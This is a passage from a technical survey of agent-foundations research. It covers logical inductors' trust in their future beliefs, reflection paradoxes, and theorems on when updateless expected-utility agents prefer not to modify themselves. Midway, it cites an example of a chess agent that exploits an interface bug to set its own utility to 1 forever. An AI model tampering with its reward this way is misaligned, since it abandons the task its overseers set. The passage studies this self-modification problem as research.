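Dividing by Eₙ("w") gives roughly the desired property, that the inductor assigns Aₙ a probability of at least pₙ conditional on its future self assigning Aₙ more than pₙ. This works only if Eₙ("w") does not tend to zero. If the inductor considers it less and less likely that it will ever be confident of Aₙ, the error in the theorem can be larger than both sides, and the conditional probability could be anything.

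A trader enforces the inequality. Let the threshold be 0.95, and let H be the claim that the price of A on day m will be above it. Suppose that today H costs 0.20 and "A and H" costs 0.10, so the inductor gives A only a 50 per cent chance on the supposition H. The trader buys one share of "A and H" and sells 0.95 shares of H, which leaves it with 9 cents in cash. There are two cases on day m:

- If the price of A is not above 0.95, the inductor knows this, both holdings are worth about nothing, and the trader keeps its 9 cents.
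- If the price of A is, say, 0.97, the inductor knows that H is true. The trader sells its share for about 0.97 and buys back the 0.95 shares of H for about 0.95, gaining another 2 cents.

The trader never risks more than a dollar because it waits until day m before opening another position. If such mispricing kept recurring, the trader's profit would grow without limit.

The ramp matters when the price on day m is extremely close to 0.95. The inductor may then be unable to tell whether H is true, so without the ramp, H might sell for any price and the trader could lose money when it closes its position. With the ramp, both holdings pay out in proportion to w, which is close to zero near the threshold and hardly changes with a small error about the price.

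The trader profits from prices on two days, whether or not A is true. So the argument shows that the inductor's present and future opinions are consistent with each other, but not that the future opinions are accurate. Separate calibration theorems give evidence of accuracy, but they have limits. *Logical Induction* considers groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where the sentences in each group are all true if a certain very distant digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should price each sentence at 0.5. But after a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences it has priced at 0.5 are true, and after a much larger false group, nearly all are false.

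### "My future probability will be below 0.5"

Now let Aₙ be equivalent to "Pₘ(Aₙ) < 0.5". If the future price Pₘ(Aₙ) is at least 0.5, then Aₙ is false. *Logical Induction* notes that the inductor learns this, so its price for "Aₙ, and Pₘ(Aₙ) ≥ 0.5" tends to zero. A natural way to express self-trust therefore fails here, because it would require the present probability of Aₙ to be at least 0.5 on the supposition that the future price is at least 0.5.

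No sensible reasoner could satisfy the sharp version here. It would have to give the supposition probability zero, and so be certain that its future price for Aₙ will be below 0.5. That would make it certain of Aₙ. If it expects its price not to change on average, it would then expect its future self to be almost certain of Aₙ, which contradicts a future price below 0.5.

The inductor's answers depend on how precise the supposition is. If it supposes that the future price is exactly 0.5, it gives Aₙ a very low probability, because 0.5 is not below 0.5. It gives Aₙ a probability of about 0.5 if it supposes only that the future price is extremely close to 0.5. It already expects the price to be that close, so the supposition adds almost no information, and it still cannot predict on which side of 0.5 the price will fall.

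The theorem agrees with both answers. With a threshold of 0.49 and a ramp of width 0.005, w is almost certainly 1, so the inductor must give Aₙ a probability of at least about 0.49, which it does. With a threshold of 0.5, w is positive only when the future price is above 0.5. In those cases Aₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is about zero, and the right side must be too. This is possible because the future price will almost certainly be so close to 0.5 that w is close to zero even if the price is above 0.5, whereas a sharp threshold would give full weight to a price of 0.5000001.

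The imprecision thus lets the inductor trust its future self in general without deferring to it on the specific sentence it is bound to get wrong.

### Comparison with Löb's theorem

A proof-based agent can prove "if A is provable, then A" only if it can already prove A. A logical inductor, by contrast, can trust its future self even about a claim it now thinks is false. Suppose it currently assigns A a probability of 0.05. Since it expects no change in this probability on average, it can assign a probability of at most about 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 per cent, to the probability later rising above 0.95. But conditional on that rise, it assigns A a probability of at least about 0.95.

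Löb's argument fails at the same step as in Armstrong's analysis. If we replace "A is provable" with "the future price of A is above p", D3 holds only within the margin of error that the introspection theorem allows. The inductor's trust in its future beliefs is also weaker than line 8 of Löb's proof, because it is a conditional probability that allows exceptions.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* considers a logic with a belief operator and an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction F. The agent then believes "if I believe F, then F" and, by Löb's theorem, also believes F. A logical inductor can similarly become nearly certain that its future price for F will be close to zero, but this does not lead it to believe F. Garrabrant and colleagues say the inductor avoids such paradoxes because it uses probabilities. They have no special belief operator and express claims about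 beliefs as ordinary sentences about a program.

The future self has seen more theorems and takes account of more traders, so it is no weaker than the present one. The inductor does not need to predict its future self's choices. The theorem applies even when m is 2ⁿ and computing the prices for day m on day n would be hopeless. But it applies to only one sequence of sentences at a time, and does not state that the inductor believes the general claim that its future self deserves trust about everything.

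### Beliefs about consistency

A logical inductor's trust in its own prices differs from its trust in T, the theory that supplies its theorems. For any computable function g, let Cₙ be the sentence "no proof in T of at most g(n) symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, each Cₙ is a theorem, because it can be proved by checking the finitely many proofs of that length. Provability induction then implies that Pₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1. This holds however fast g grows, because Cₙ only has to name g and n and so stays short. The inductor therefore does not need the long proofs of these sentences, which a proof-based parent with limited time cannot count on finding.

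By the same argument, an inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to trust standard set theory for proofs of any such length, if that set theory is consistent. *Logical Induction* notes that this is unimpressive on its own, because a program could simply assume that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. Unlike that program, the inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories early. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, its probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

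Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the unrestricted claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the inductor's limiting probability for it is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem prover never outputs anything that rules out non-standard numbers, one of which might code a "proof" of a contradiction. The inductor therefore becomes confident that each search one can specify in this way will fail to find a contradiction, but never certain that all searches will fail.

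This open-mindedness lets one condition an inductor on any sentence consistent with its theory, and the result is a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. So one can assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent and keep all the theorems above. If the limiting probability of consistency were 1, one could not instead assume inconsistency, which is also compatible with the axioms.

### Should anyone defer to a future self?

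In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar principle, that if a rational person supposes they will later give A probability r, their probability for A under that supposition should be r. The inductor nearly satisfies this. If w picks out a narrow band around r, with ramps at both edges, the weighted theorem implies that the inductor's probability for Aₙ, given that its later probability falls in the band, is close to r, as long as it does not become ever more certain that its later probability will fall outside the band.

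The usual objections to van Fraassen's principle concern forgetting and impaired judgement. You know what you had for dinner tonight. In a year you may give it a probability of only 10 per cent, but that is no reason to doubt it now. If you expect to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly, you should not defer to what you will believe under its influence.

Neither case arises for an inductor that keeps running as designed. Its set of theorems only grows, and *Logical Induction* proves that if the limiting probabilities of a sequence follow an efficiently computable pattern, the prices stay close to that pattern on all later days. Drugs are ruled out because Pₘ always means the output of the original program. The criterion tolerates isolated bad days, such as one on which every price is 0, but they can't keep recurring, because a trader could buy theorems for nothing on each of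 them. The theorem therefore avoids these objections by assuming that nothing tampers with the future self. An agent that someone might alter would still have to judge whether its future self is the one the theorem describes.

Another objection concerns what the supposition reveals. Dorst and colleagues call an expert "modest" if the expert is not certain of their own opinions. Suppose the expert gives world a probability 0.7 if a is actual and 0.4 if b is actual. If you learn that the expert's probability for a is 0.7, you can be certain that a is actual, so you should not adopt the 0.7. An inductor is modest only on a very fine scale, because its estimates of its own prices have a shrinking error. The sentence about a future price below 0.5 depends on that remaining uncertainty.

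### A liar-like paradox for reflection

Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a much weaker principle than van Fraassen's. Let Cr(A) be the rational degree of belief in A. The principle is that Cr("A, and Cr(A) = 0") = 0. It resembles G. E. Moore's observation that there is something wrong with believing "it is raining and I don't believe it is raining". Let L be equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0". Then:

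1. Cr("L, and Cr(L) = 0") = 0, by the principle
2. Cr("L and L") = 0, because "Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L
3. Cr(L) = 0, from 2
4. L, from 3
5. Cr(L) ≠ 0, because lines 1 to 4 prove L

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument uses hardly any logic, so most standard treatments of the liar paradox do not easily block it. Schechter lists five ways out: reject the principle, accept the contradiction, deny that L has a rational degree of belief, give up one of the rules for rational degrees of belief (for instance by introducing a hierarchy of belief symbols), or give up a rule of logic such as the equivalence of "L and L" with L. All five have drawbacks. Schechter thinks that rejecting so weak a principle seems to mean giving up the search for any acceptable reflection principle.

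We can construct the same sentence for an inductor by letting Lₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(Lₙ) = 0". Its price must tend to 0. Lₙ is false whenever its price is positive, so a trader could profit by selling it if the price stayed well above 0. But the price can be exactly 0 on only finitely many days. A trader could buy a full share on day n if the price is at most 1/2ⁿ, and smoothly reduce its order to zero as the price rises to 2/2ⁿ. It would spend at most $2 in total and gain $1 from every day on which the price is exactly 0, since Lₙ is then a theorem. So from some day on, the price is positive but tiny, and Lₙ is false. Lines 1 to 3 hold only approximately for this inductor, and line 4 does not follow, because a price close to 0 is not 0.

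The limiting probabilities are exact, so they need a separate answer. Over Peano arithmetic, let L be a sentence equivalent to "P∞(L) = 0". The limit gives probability 0 only to sentences that the theory refutes. If P∞(L) were 0, Peano arithmetic would refute L, so L would be false and P∞(L) would not be 0, which is a contradiction. So P∞(L) is positive. The conjunction in line 1 is equivalent to L, so it also has positive probability, and the limit violates Schechter's principle.

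A logical inductor takes the first way out. The self-trust theorem still holds because its continuous weights cannot isolate the case where a price is exactly 0. This suggests that Schechter's verdict on that option is too pessimistic, at least for reasoners who accept approximate principles. Schechter also mentions two older paradoxes, due to Michael Caie and Campbell-Moore, that depend on a sharp threshold at one half, which a ramp there removes.

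### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues look for a principle that permits deference to modest experts but rules out the adviser who is always wrong. Their answer is "total trust": for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

They prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, this is equivalent to preferring to base every decision on the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. For modest experts, it is weaker than van Fraassen's equation.

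The same inequality restricted to the truth of sentences is too weak. In one of their examples, you give three possible worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. You trust the expert about every proposition, even conditional on other propositions. A bet pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. Whatever the expert's opinions turn out to be, the expert will expect a gain and take the bet, but you expect to lose 0.26, so you would rather make this decision yourself.

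The self-trust theorem covers only the truth of sentences, so on its own it would leave this gap open. The weighted theorem before it covers quantities as well. If w is a ramp that starts where the future estimate of Xₙ reaches t, it gives

Eₙ("Xₙ · w") ≳ t · Eₙ("w"),

which is total trust with a soft threshold. The softness is necessary here too. Total trust with exact thresholds implies Schechter's weak principle, and Dorst and colleagues avoid the paradox because their propositions are sets of worlds, which need not include one that refers to its own probability.

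The equivalence between trusting and delegating does not automatically carry over to logical inductors, because an inductor's trust is only approximate and holds only in the long run. An agent that must choose on a particular day whether to let its future self decide needs a theorem about choices.

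## Proving that an expected-utility maximiser has no wish to modify itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study choices directly, treating each moment of decision as a separate agent. An earlier agent trusts a later one if it doesn't want to modify it, which depends on the modifications available. They prove, in what they call mathematical sketches, that an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself, under certain assumptions about what it expects from its own decisions. They do not use the self-trust theorem for logical inductors as a premise.

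### Policies, self-modifying actions and imitations

An observation is all the information the agent has when it makes a decision, including its memories. Each observation has its own set of available actions, and a policy picks one of them for every observation. Demski and colleagues call an observation paired with an action a "policy-point", but we will call it a "response".

A self-modifying action has outward effects and also forces the agent to give particular responses to other observations. Every self-modifying action a has an imitation â, which looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

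Any policy can now be turned into one that behaves the same way without modifying anything. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself at the first observation so that it turns left instead of right at the second. The "effective policy" is to pretend to rewire at the first observation and turn left at the second. If a modification forces a response that is also self-modifying, one repeats the replacement until no self-modifying actions remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this always ends in a single result, which excludes endless loops and pairs of modifications that force conflicting responses. They also assume that modifications always work and that their effects do not depend on the policy they change.

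The agent has prior beliefs and a utility function. Two expected utilities matter, both calculated from the prior:

- V(π) is the expected utility given that the agent's policy is π.
- V(o: b) is the expected utility given that the agent's response to observation o is b.

The agent evaluates these before it knows its own policy, so it can suppose "My response to o is b" without already knowing whether that is true.

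### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Many decision theories give an agent a reason to modify itself. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45. After heads, paying only loses you $10, so you should refuse under causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories. An agent that follows either would want to commit to paying before the flip. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent that could commit early would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make in the moment.

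Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses the action that its prior beliefs rate best as a response to the present observation. After heads, it still gives tails a weight of one half, so it pays. This version is now called UDT 1.0. If π₀ is the agent's actual policy, the rule is

π₀(o) = the available action b with the highest V(o: b).

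The definition is circular, because V depends on what the agent believes about π₀, but a program that can refer to its own code can still follow it.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it assigns to pressing green in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is below one third. An agent that expects to press red therefore presses it both times and gets $5. If the two rounds looked exactly alike, they would count as one observation, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

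Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π₀ = the policy π with the highest V(π).

Pressing green both times is worth $10, so UDT 1.1 does that regardless of what it would have expected itself to do. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that this calculation doesn't depend on any input. Once the agent has found and stored the best policy, it only has to look up its responses.

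### A theorem for agents that choose everything at once

An environment could punish every agent that leaves itself unmodified, and then no theorem could show that such agents have no wish to modify themselves. Demski and colleagues therefore require decision problems to be fair. A fair problem may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Their first version of this requirement, Policy Fairness, is that V(π) depends only on the effective policy of π.

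Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The effective policy of any self-modifying policy π contains no self-modifying actions, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.

The agent may still be indifferent to modifying itself. Moving to faster hardware might change none of its responses, and the move would then have no value under Policy Fairness. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) settles such ties by letting an agent modify itself only for a strict gain, since otherwise the effort is pointless.

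Demski and colleagues find their result unsatisfying because it is too easy. An agent using UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later. Powerful agents cannot realistically work like this, and need to do some new thinking when they meet a new situation. The theorem therefore does nothing to satisfy the Vingean principle.

Earlier work has the same limitation. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can replace their policy or their utility function at every step. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time, it gains by exploiting the bug. They conclude that the ability to self-modify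 is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges them by its current utility function. The limitation is that their agent anticipates these consequences by applying the exact policy it will have at each later step, so it predicts every choice its successor would make.

### A theorem that assumes good coordination

UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it chooses one response while still uncertain about the others. But in the button game, it can also have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose q is below one third, and in the first round the agent has an extra option that presses green and also forces it to press green in the second round. That option is worth $10, and every other option is worth at most $5.

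Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy π is at least as good as the agent's actual policy overall, then each of its responses must also look at least as good:

if V(π) ≥ V(π₀), then V(o: π(o)) ≥ V(o: π₀(o)) for every observation o.

If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation o. Then π₀(o) would be self-modifying and better than every ordinary action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective policy of π₀ is exactly as good as π₀. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response to o is at least as good as π₀(o). But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the supposition.

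Policy Coordination almost assumes the conclusion. The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". In the button game the assumption fails when q is below one third, because green looks worse in each round even though pressing it twice is the better policy. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's instances at different times as players in a game and gives an example of a similar trap, a stable pattern in which they punish one another.

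### A theorem in which the agent reasons about its own rule

The third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others. Suppose the agent is at observation o and considers a self-modifying action a, which would force the response c at another observation o′. Let V(b, c) be the expected utility given that the agent responds to o with b and to o′ with c. The "best pair" is the ordinary action at o and the response at o′ that together maximise V.

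The assumptions refer to a later response in two ways. The agent can suppose "I will respond with c", which names the action, or "I will respond with whichever action has the highest expected utility", which only describes it. The agent can be certain of the second statement without knowing which action fits the description.

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, at an observation other than the present one, and the response it forces is not itself self-modifying.
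- Fine-Grained Fairness: taking a is worth exactly as much as taking the imitation â, given that the agent would respond to o′ with c anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent knows its later response only by the description "the one that belongs to the best pair". The best ordinary action now must then be worth at least as much as the best pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response to o′ that looks best on its own is the one that belongs to the best pair.
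- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its later response will be whichever one UDT 1.0 selects.

The proof bounds the value of a from above, one step at a time:

1. V(o: a) = V(â, c), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the highest V(b, c) for any ordinary action b, because â is such an action.
3. That is at most the value of the best pair, because c is only one of the possible later responses.
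4. The best pair is worth at most as much as the best ordinary action now, given that the later response is the one that belongs to the best pair. This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. By Action Coordination, the value stays the same if the description changes to "whichever response looks best on its own".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that this description fits its later response. Dropping the condition changes nothing, and what remains is the highest V(o: b) for any ordinary action b.

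So a is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion by reasoning about the rule it will follow, without having to know which action the rule will produce. In that respect the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle.

Demski and colleagues also give an earlier variant with a stronger conclusion, that a self-modifying action is never better than its imitation. The variant requires that knowing one response never changes which other response is best. The button game violates this for every q, since each colour is the best reply to itself. Action Coordination is less strict and can hold in the button game when q is above one third, because the agent then prefers green in each round, and green belongs to the best pair.

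### An agent that would pay to bind itself

A small example shows which assumption carries the weight. At the first observation the agent picks L or R, and at the second it picks l or r. The payoffs are:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 4 |
| R | 6 | 0 |

The agent also has a self-modifying version of L that forces l at the second observation. By Fine-Grained Fairness this is worth 10.

An agent that is certain it will later pick l expects 10 from ordinary L, so it gains nothing by binding itself. An agent that gives l a probability of only 0.9 expects 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 4 = 9.4 from L and 0.9 · 6 = 5.4 from R. Binding itself raises its expected payoff from 9.4 to 10, so it would give up as much as 0.6 in payoff to do so.

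Four of the five assumptions can hold for this second agent. The modification changes a single response and has the value that Fine-Grained Fairness requires. There is no coordination problem, because l is worth 6 more than r whatever the agent does first. The agent can also be certain that it will later pick whichever response it then calculates to be best, but it is unsure what that calculation will return.

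The remaining assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax. The best pair is L and l, worth 10. When the agent supposes only that its later response will be the one in the best pair, it still gives r a probability of 0.1, so it values L at only 9.4. The assumption requires at least 10, so it fails here.

The example has only four payoffs, so there is little reason to doubt that the calculation will return l. A real decision may take more calculation than the agent can do beforehand, which leaves it logically uncertain about its own choice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* bounds the harm from this uncertainty. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, no self-modifying action is better than the best ordinary one by more than ε. The proof uses the assumption only once and the steps after it are exact, so the error doesn't grow. In the example, both the shortfall and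 the gain from binding are 0.6. Under this bound, an agent with a small shortfall would still leave itself alone if modifying itself lost more utility than the shortfall.

An agent can be unsure what it will choose later without distrusting that choice, though. The second agent wants to bind itself because r would be a mistake. If it thought its later calculation would return r only when r was the better response, it would have good reason to leave the choice open. The theorem does not describe this situation well, because UDT 1.0 evaluates both decisions with the same prior, so the later self has no better judgement than the earlier one. If the later self did have better judgement, Fine-Grained Fairness would also become doubtful, because choosing l after further thought, unlike being forced to choose it, is evidence that l is good.

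### What the third theorem asks for

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax a rather strong assumption. The agent must know, or overestimate, how valuable its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which is much more than being confident that a good player will find a good move. They consider the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

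The assumption can hold even when the agent overestimates how well it will choose, because all the expected values are the agent's own. Suppose the agent in the example is certain that it will pick l but actually picks r. It sees no reason to bind itself, chooses L, and gets 4. The theorem shows that an agent that trusts its decisions enough will not modify them, but it doesn't show that this trust is justified.

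Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". An edit to an agent's source code can change many responses, and a successor with a new design might differ in all of them. A three-round button game shows why it matters that a modification may change only one response. The agent gets $10 for pressing green every time, $5 for pressing red every time, and nothing otherwise, and it expects to press red throughout. Action Coordination holds because, for any two rounds, pressing red in both is best given that the agent expects red in the remaining round. Forcing green in one other round gains nothing, but an action that pressed green now and forced green in both other rounds would double the payoff, so the agent would take it.

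They think it should be possible to loosen this restriction considerably, though not to remove it for agents that learn from experience. The formalism also treats self-modifying actions as a separate class of actions that are certain to work. Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on this point. In that paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation.

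The last criticism concerns nested expected values. Action Coordination, for instance, requires the agent to be certain of a statement about its own expected utilities, so its prior has to describe itself. Demski and colleagues suggest building the theorem on the self-describing distribution of Christiano and colleagues, but add that the result would still be somewhat unrealistic because that distribution is not computationally feasible.

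The reflection principle would also be little help with actions the agent is almost sure not to take, which UDT 1.0 still has to evaluate. An agent that is certain it will pick l gives "I will pick r" a probability of 0, and the usual definition of conditional expectation then leaves the value of r undefined. In the example, the agent can still compare l with r only because the table supplies the payoffs.

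## Extending the proof to agents with limited computation

The third theorem of Demski and colleagues requires an agent to know in advance how valuable its later choice will be. An agent with limited computing power can only estimate this. A logical inductor's prices improve with experience, which seems to make it a natural source of estimates, but its guarantees mostly concern sentences that a theorem prover eventually settles, and an agent also has to value the actions it decides against.

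### Two early attempts

The researcher Diffractor wrote up two early attempts to prove tiling with logical inductors. The first, by a colleague, concerns an agent that outputs 0 or 1 every day forever. A known function turns the whole sequence of actions into a utility between 0 and 1. Each day the agent estimates the utility of each action, assuming it will choose all later actions by the same method, and takes the action with the higher estimate. Individual actions affect total utility less and less over time, so the argument rescales utility each day to keep the difference between the two actions from becoming negligible.

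Let B be any efficient program that outputs actions. For any fixed number of steps c, the agent eventually expects no gain from letting B choose its next c actions. For one step, this holds because the agent compares B's action with its own and takes the better one. For later steps, tomorrow's agent will also rate its own choice at least as highly as B's, and the theorem on expected future expectations lets today's agent adopt that judgement.

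The proof breaks down in three places if one tries to generalise it:

- B may not look at the environment or at the agent's prices, because the agent has to write out B's actions explicitly. The agent therefore prefers itself only to programs that it could simulate in full, which leaves out any rival of similar power.
- The agent must value its own choices correctly even after histories that never happened. If B had chosen the last few actions, the past would differ from the one the agent learned from. The proof assumes accuracy for all 2ᶜ ways of altering the last c actions.
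- The number c can't grow with time. If the nth of these histories takes 2ⁿ days to learn and a new one becomes relevant every day, there may never be a day on which the agent values all of them accurately.

Diffractor's other attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, had appeared by August 2018 and looks only one step ahead. At each step the agent outputs an action and a program that will act as its successor. It chooses the pair with the highest expected utility, conditional on its choosing that pair. The argument makes four assumptions:

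1. The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the specific action the agent takes.
2. The environment is fair. Learning that the agent itself chose some action is no worse news than learning that another program chose the same action.
3. Tomorrow's agent can compute what any rival program would do, and can do the same.
4. On the supposition that the agent takes a given action, its present estimate of utility equals the estimate it expects to have tomorrow.

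The first assumption is a forerunner of Faith in Joint Argmax, and it can fail. Suppose the agent plays Matching Pennies against a perfect predictor and evaluates each option by what it would have earned against the predictor's actual move. Heads and tails each look worth 0.5, but "I take an action" is worth 0 because the predictor always wins. An agent that conditions on its own action rates all three at 0, so it satisfies the assumption.

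To illustrate the third assumption, suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and another program contains all the steps. The agent would gain by turning itself into that program, even though the environment is fair. But if the agent can compute the program's next move, it can copy that move without changing itself.

Suppose that handing over to a rival program looks strictly better to the agent today than remaining a maximiser of expected utility. Tomorrow's maximiser will know the rival's next action and successor, and could choose the same ones. Its own choice is therefore at least as good by tomorrow's estimates. The fourth assumption implies that the agent already believes this today, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument applies at every later step, so a maximiser keeps choosing maximisers as successors.

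Diffractor considered the proof unsatisfactory because it relies on exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The proof also conflicts with exploration. Expected utility conditional on an action is defined only if the action has nonzero probability, so agents are usually made to try each action occasionally. But such an agent sometimes takes an action it considers inferior, and the proof then fails at the step that requires tomorrow's maximiser to do at least as well as the rival.

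The fourth assumption is false in general. Diffractor thought it should hold if tomorrow's agent is certain to know whether the supposition was true. A commenter objected that inductors never become certain of some true sentences, because the theory cannot decide them. Diffractor answered that the sentences in this proof concern the agent's own action and are settled the same day, but later admitted being less confident in the assumption.

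### Actions the agent expects never to take

The self-trust theorem does not help with this problem. The expected utility of an action a is

E(u | a) = E(u · 1(a)) / P(a),

where 1(a) is 1 if the agent takes a and 0 otherwise. If P(a) is 0.001, an error of only 0.0003 in the numerator changes the result by 0.3. An inductor's errors shrink over time, but P(a) may shrink faster, which also limits the self-trust theorem.

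Traders cannot correct these estimates either, because a bet on the utility of a, conditional on the agent taking a, is called off if the agent does something else. If the agent never takes a, nobody loses money on an absurd price. According to *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, the useful guarantees apply only if the probabilities of the action on all days add up to infinity. A probability of 1/n on day n is enough, but 1/n² is not, because the agent would then expect to take the action fewer than two times in total.

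Bad estimates can then be self-reinforcing. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent believes it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects the action to lead to disaster and never takes it, so it never gets evidence that would test the belief.

Demski's essay *coherent care*, written while he was looking for his next tiling theorem, discusses what evidential decision theory should do about actions with probability zero. One option is to forbid them, but Demski sees a real defect in this: whoever supplies the agent's beliefs can dictate its action by giving all the others probability zero. Another option is to give the agent a "trembling hand", so that it takes every action with at least some small probability, and to study what happens as that probability approaches zero. He likes this option because agents that learn from experience also need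 to try things. However, a trembling hand is a form of exploration, so it brings back Diffractor's conflict.

### A better prior for updateless agents

Updateless decision theory (UDT) adds another problem. A UDT agent acts on its prior beliefs, and the early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything. An agent that kept to commitments based on those prices would be acting on essentially arbitrary beliefs.

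Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use later information whenever doing so benefits it. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice flips before the one that counts. Suppose you conclude from them that heads has a probability of 95 per cent.

- If Omega bases its decision on what you would do after seeing these particular flips, paying is worth 0.05 · 100 − 0.95 · 10 = −$4.50, so you should refuse. You should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
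- If Omega pays out with a probability that depends on what you would do after every possible series of practice flips, you should pay whatever you saw. Your response to this series then also affects your winnings in worlds where the practice flips came out differently.

UDT therefore behaves as if it had updated on the flips exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them into account. To generalise this, Demski and colleagues divide expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation o:

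E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o),

where φ is the supposition that the agent responds in a certain way in one branch. If φ hardly affects the probabilities of the branches or the expected utility in the other branches, only the present branch matters, and the agent acts as though it had updated. They do not yet know how to obtain such a result when the uncertainty is about computation, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation.

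*coherent care* treats the choice of a prior as a drawback of UDT. Demski writes that one of the main open questions for UDT's supporters is what a real agent's prior is, including which mathematical truths it should contain. He mentions that the prior could be part of the agent's current state, so that it can change.

### Bayesian logical induction

When an agent thinks for longer, its beliefs change even if it observes nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's full list of beliefs as an observation, so a policy assigns an action to each possible list. UDT then needs the probabilities of sentences that state such a list in full. But on any day, an inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all of those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices, so the inductor has no real price for it.

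Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution, Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. It begins with a logical inductor whose prices Qₙ already obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". Sentences that traders trade on day n are "small", and the rest are "large". No trader bets on the large sentences that day, so one can change their prices without making the market exploitable. Eisenstat uses this freedom to define new prices Pₙ. With q standing for a possible price list, the rules are:

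- For small sentences, Pₙ(A) is Qₙ(A), rounded so that only finitely many lists are possible.
- On the supposition that the list for a later day will be q, the probability of A is the price of A in q. If the supposition covers several later days, the latest one counts.
- Today's price of A is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by the probability of each list:

Pₙ(A) = Σ Pₙ("Qₙ₊₁ = q") · q(A).

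Suppose there are only two possible lists for tomorrow, the first with A at 0.9 and the second with A at 0.3. If A is at 0.6 today, each list must have probability one half. If A is at 0.9 tomorrow, the change is an ordinary Bayesian update on the sentence "tomorrow's list is the first one". This gives UDT the set of possible observations, with probabilities, that it requires.

The rules also permit a useless solution in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's, which makes the weighted average trivially correct. It would then have given probability zero to any price change that occurred. Its small beliefs would still anticipate some change, because an inductor learns that its prices move. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further constraints. They also suggest replacing the sum with an integral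 over price lists, to avoid the rounding. As they write it, the integral shrinks to zero along with the neighbourhoods it uses, so it still needs a factor to correct for their size.

An updateless agent has to suppose things like "my response to belief list q is a", which is also a large sentence, so what it has learned from small sentences must carry over to large ones. Demski and colleagues propose two constraints. The first is that the agent's expected value for X + Y should be the sum of its expected values for X and Y. The second, which Martín Soto suggested, is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances to the same extent, even very long ones. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these constraints would allow a more realistic tiling theorem. An earlier project by Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it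 was not very good, and the project did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### Agents that must test what they reject

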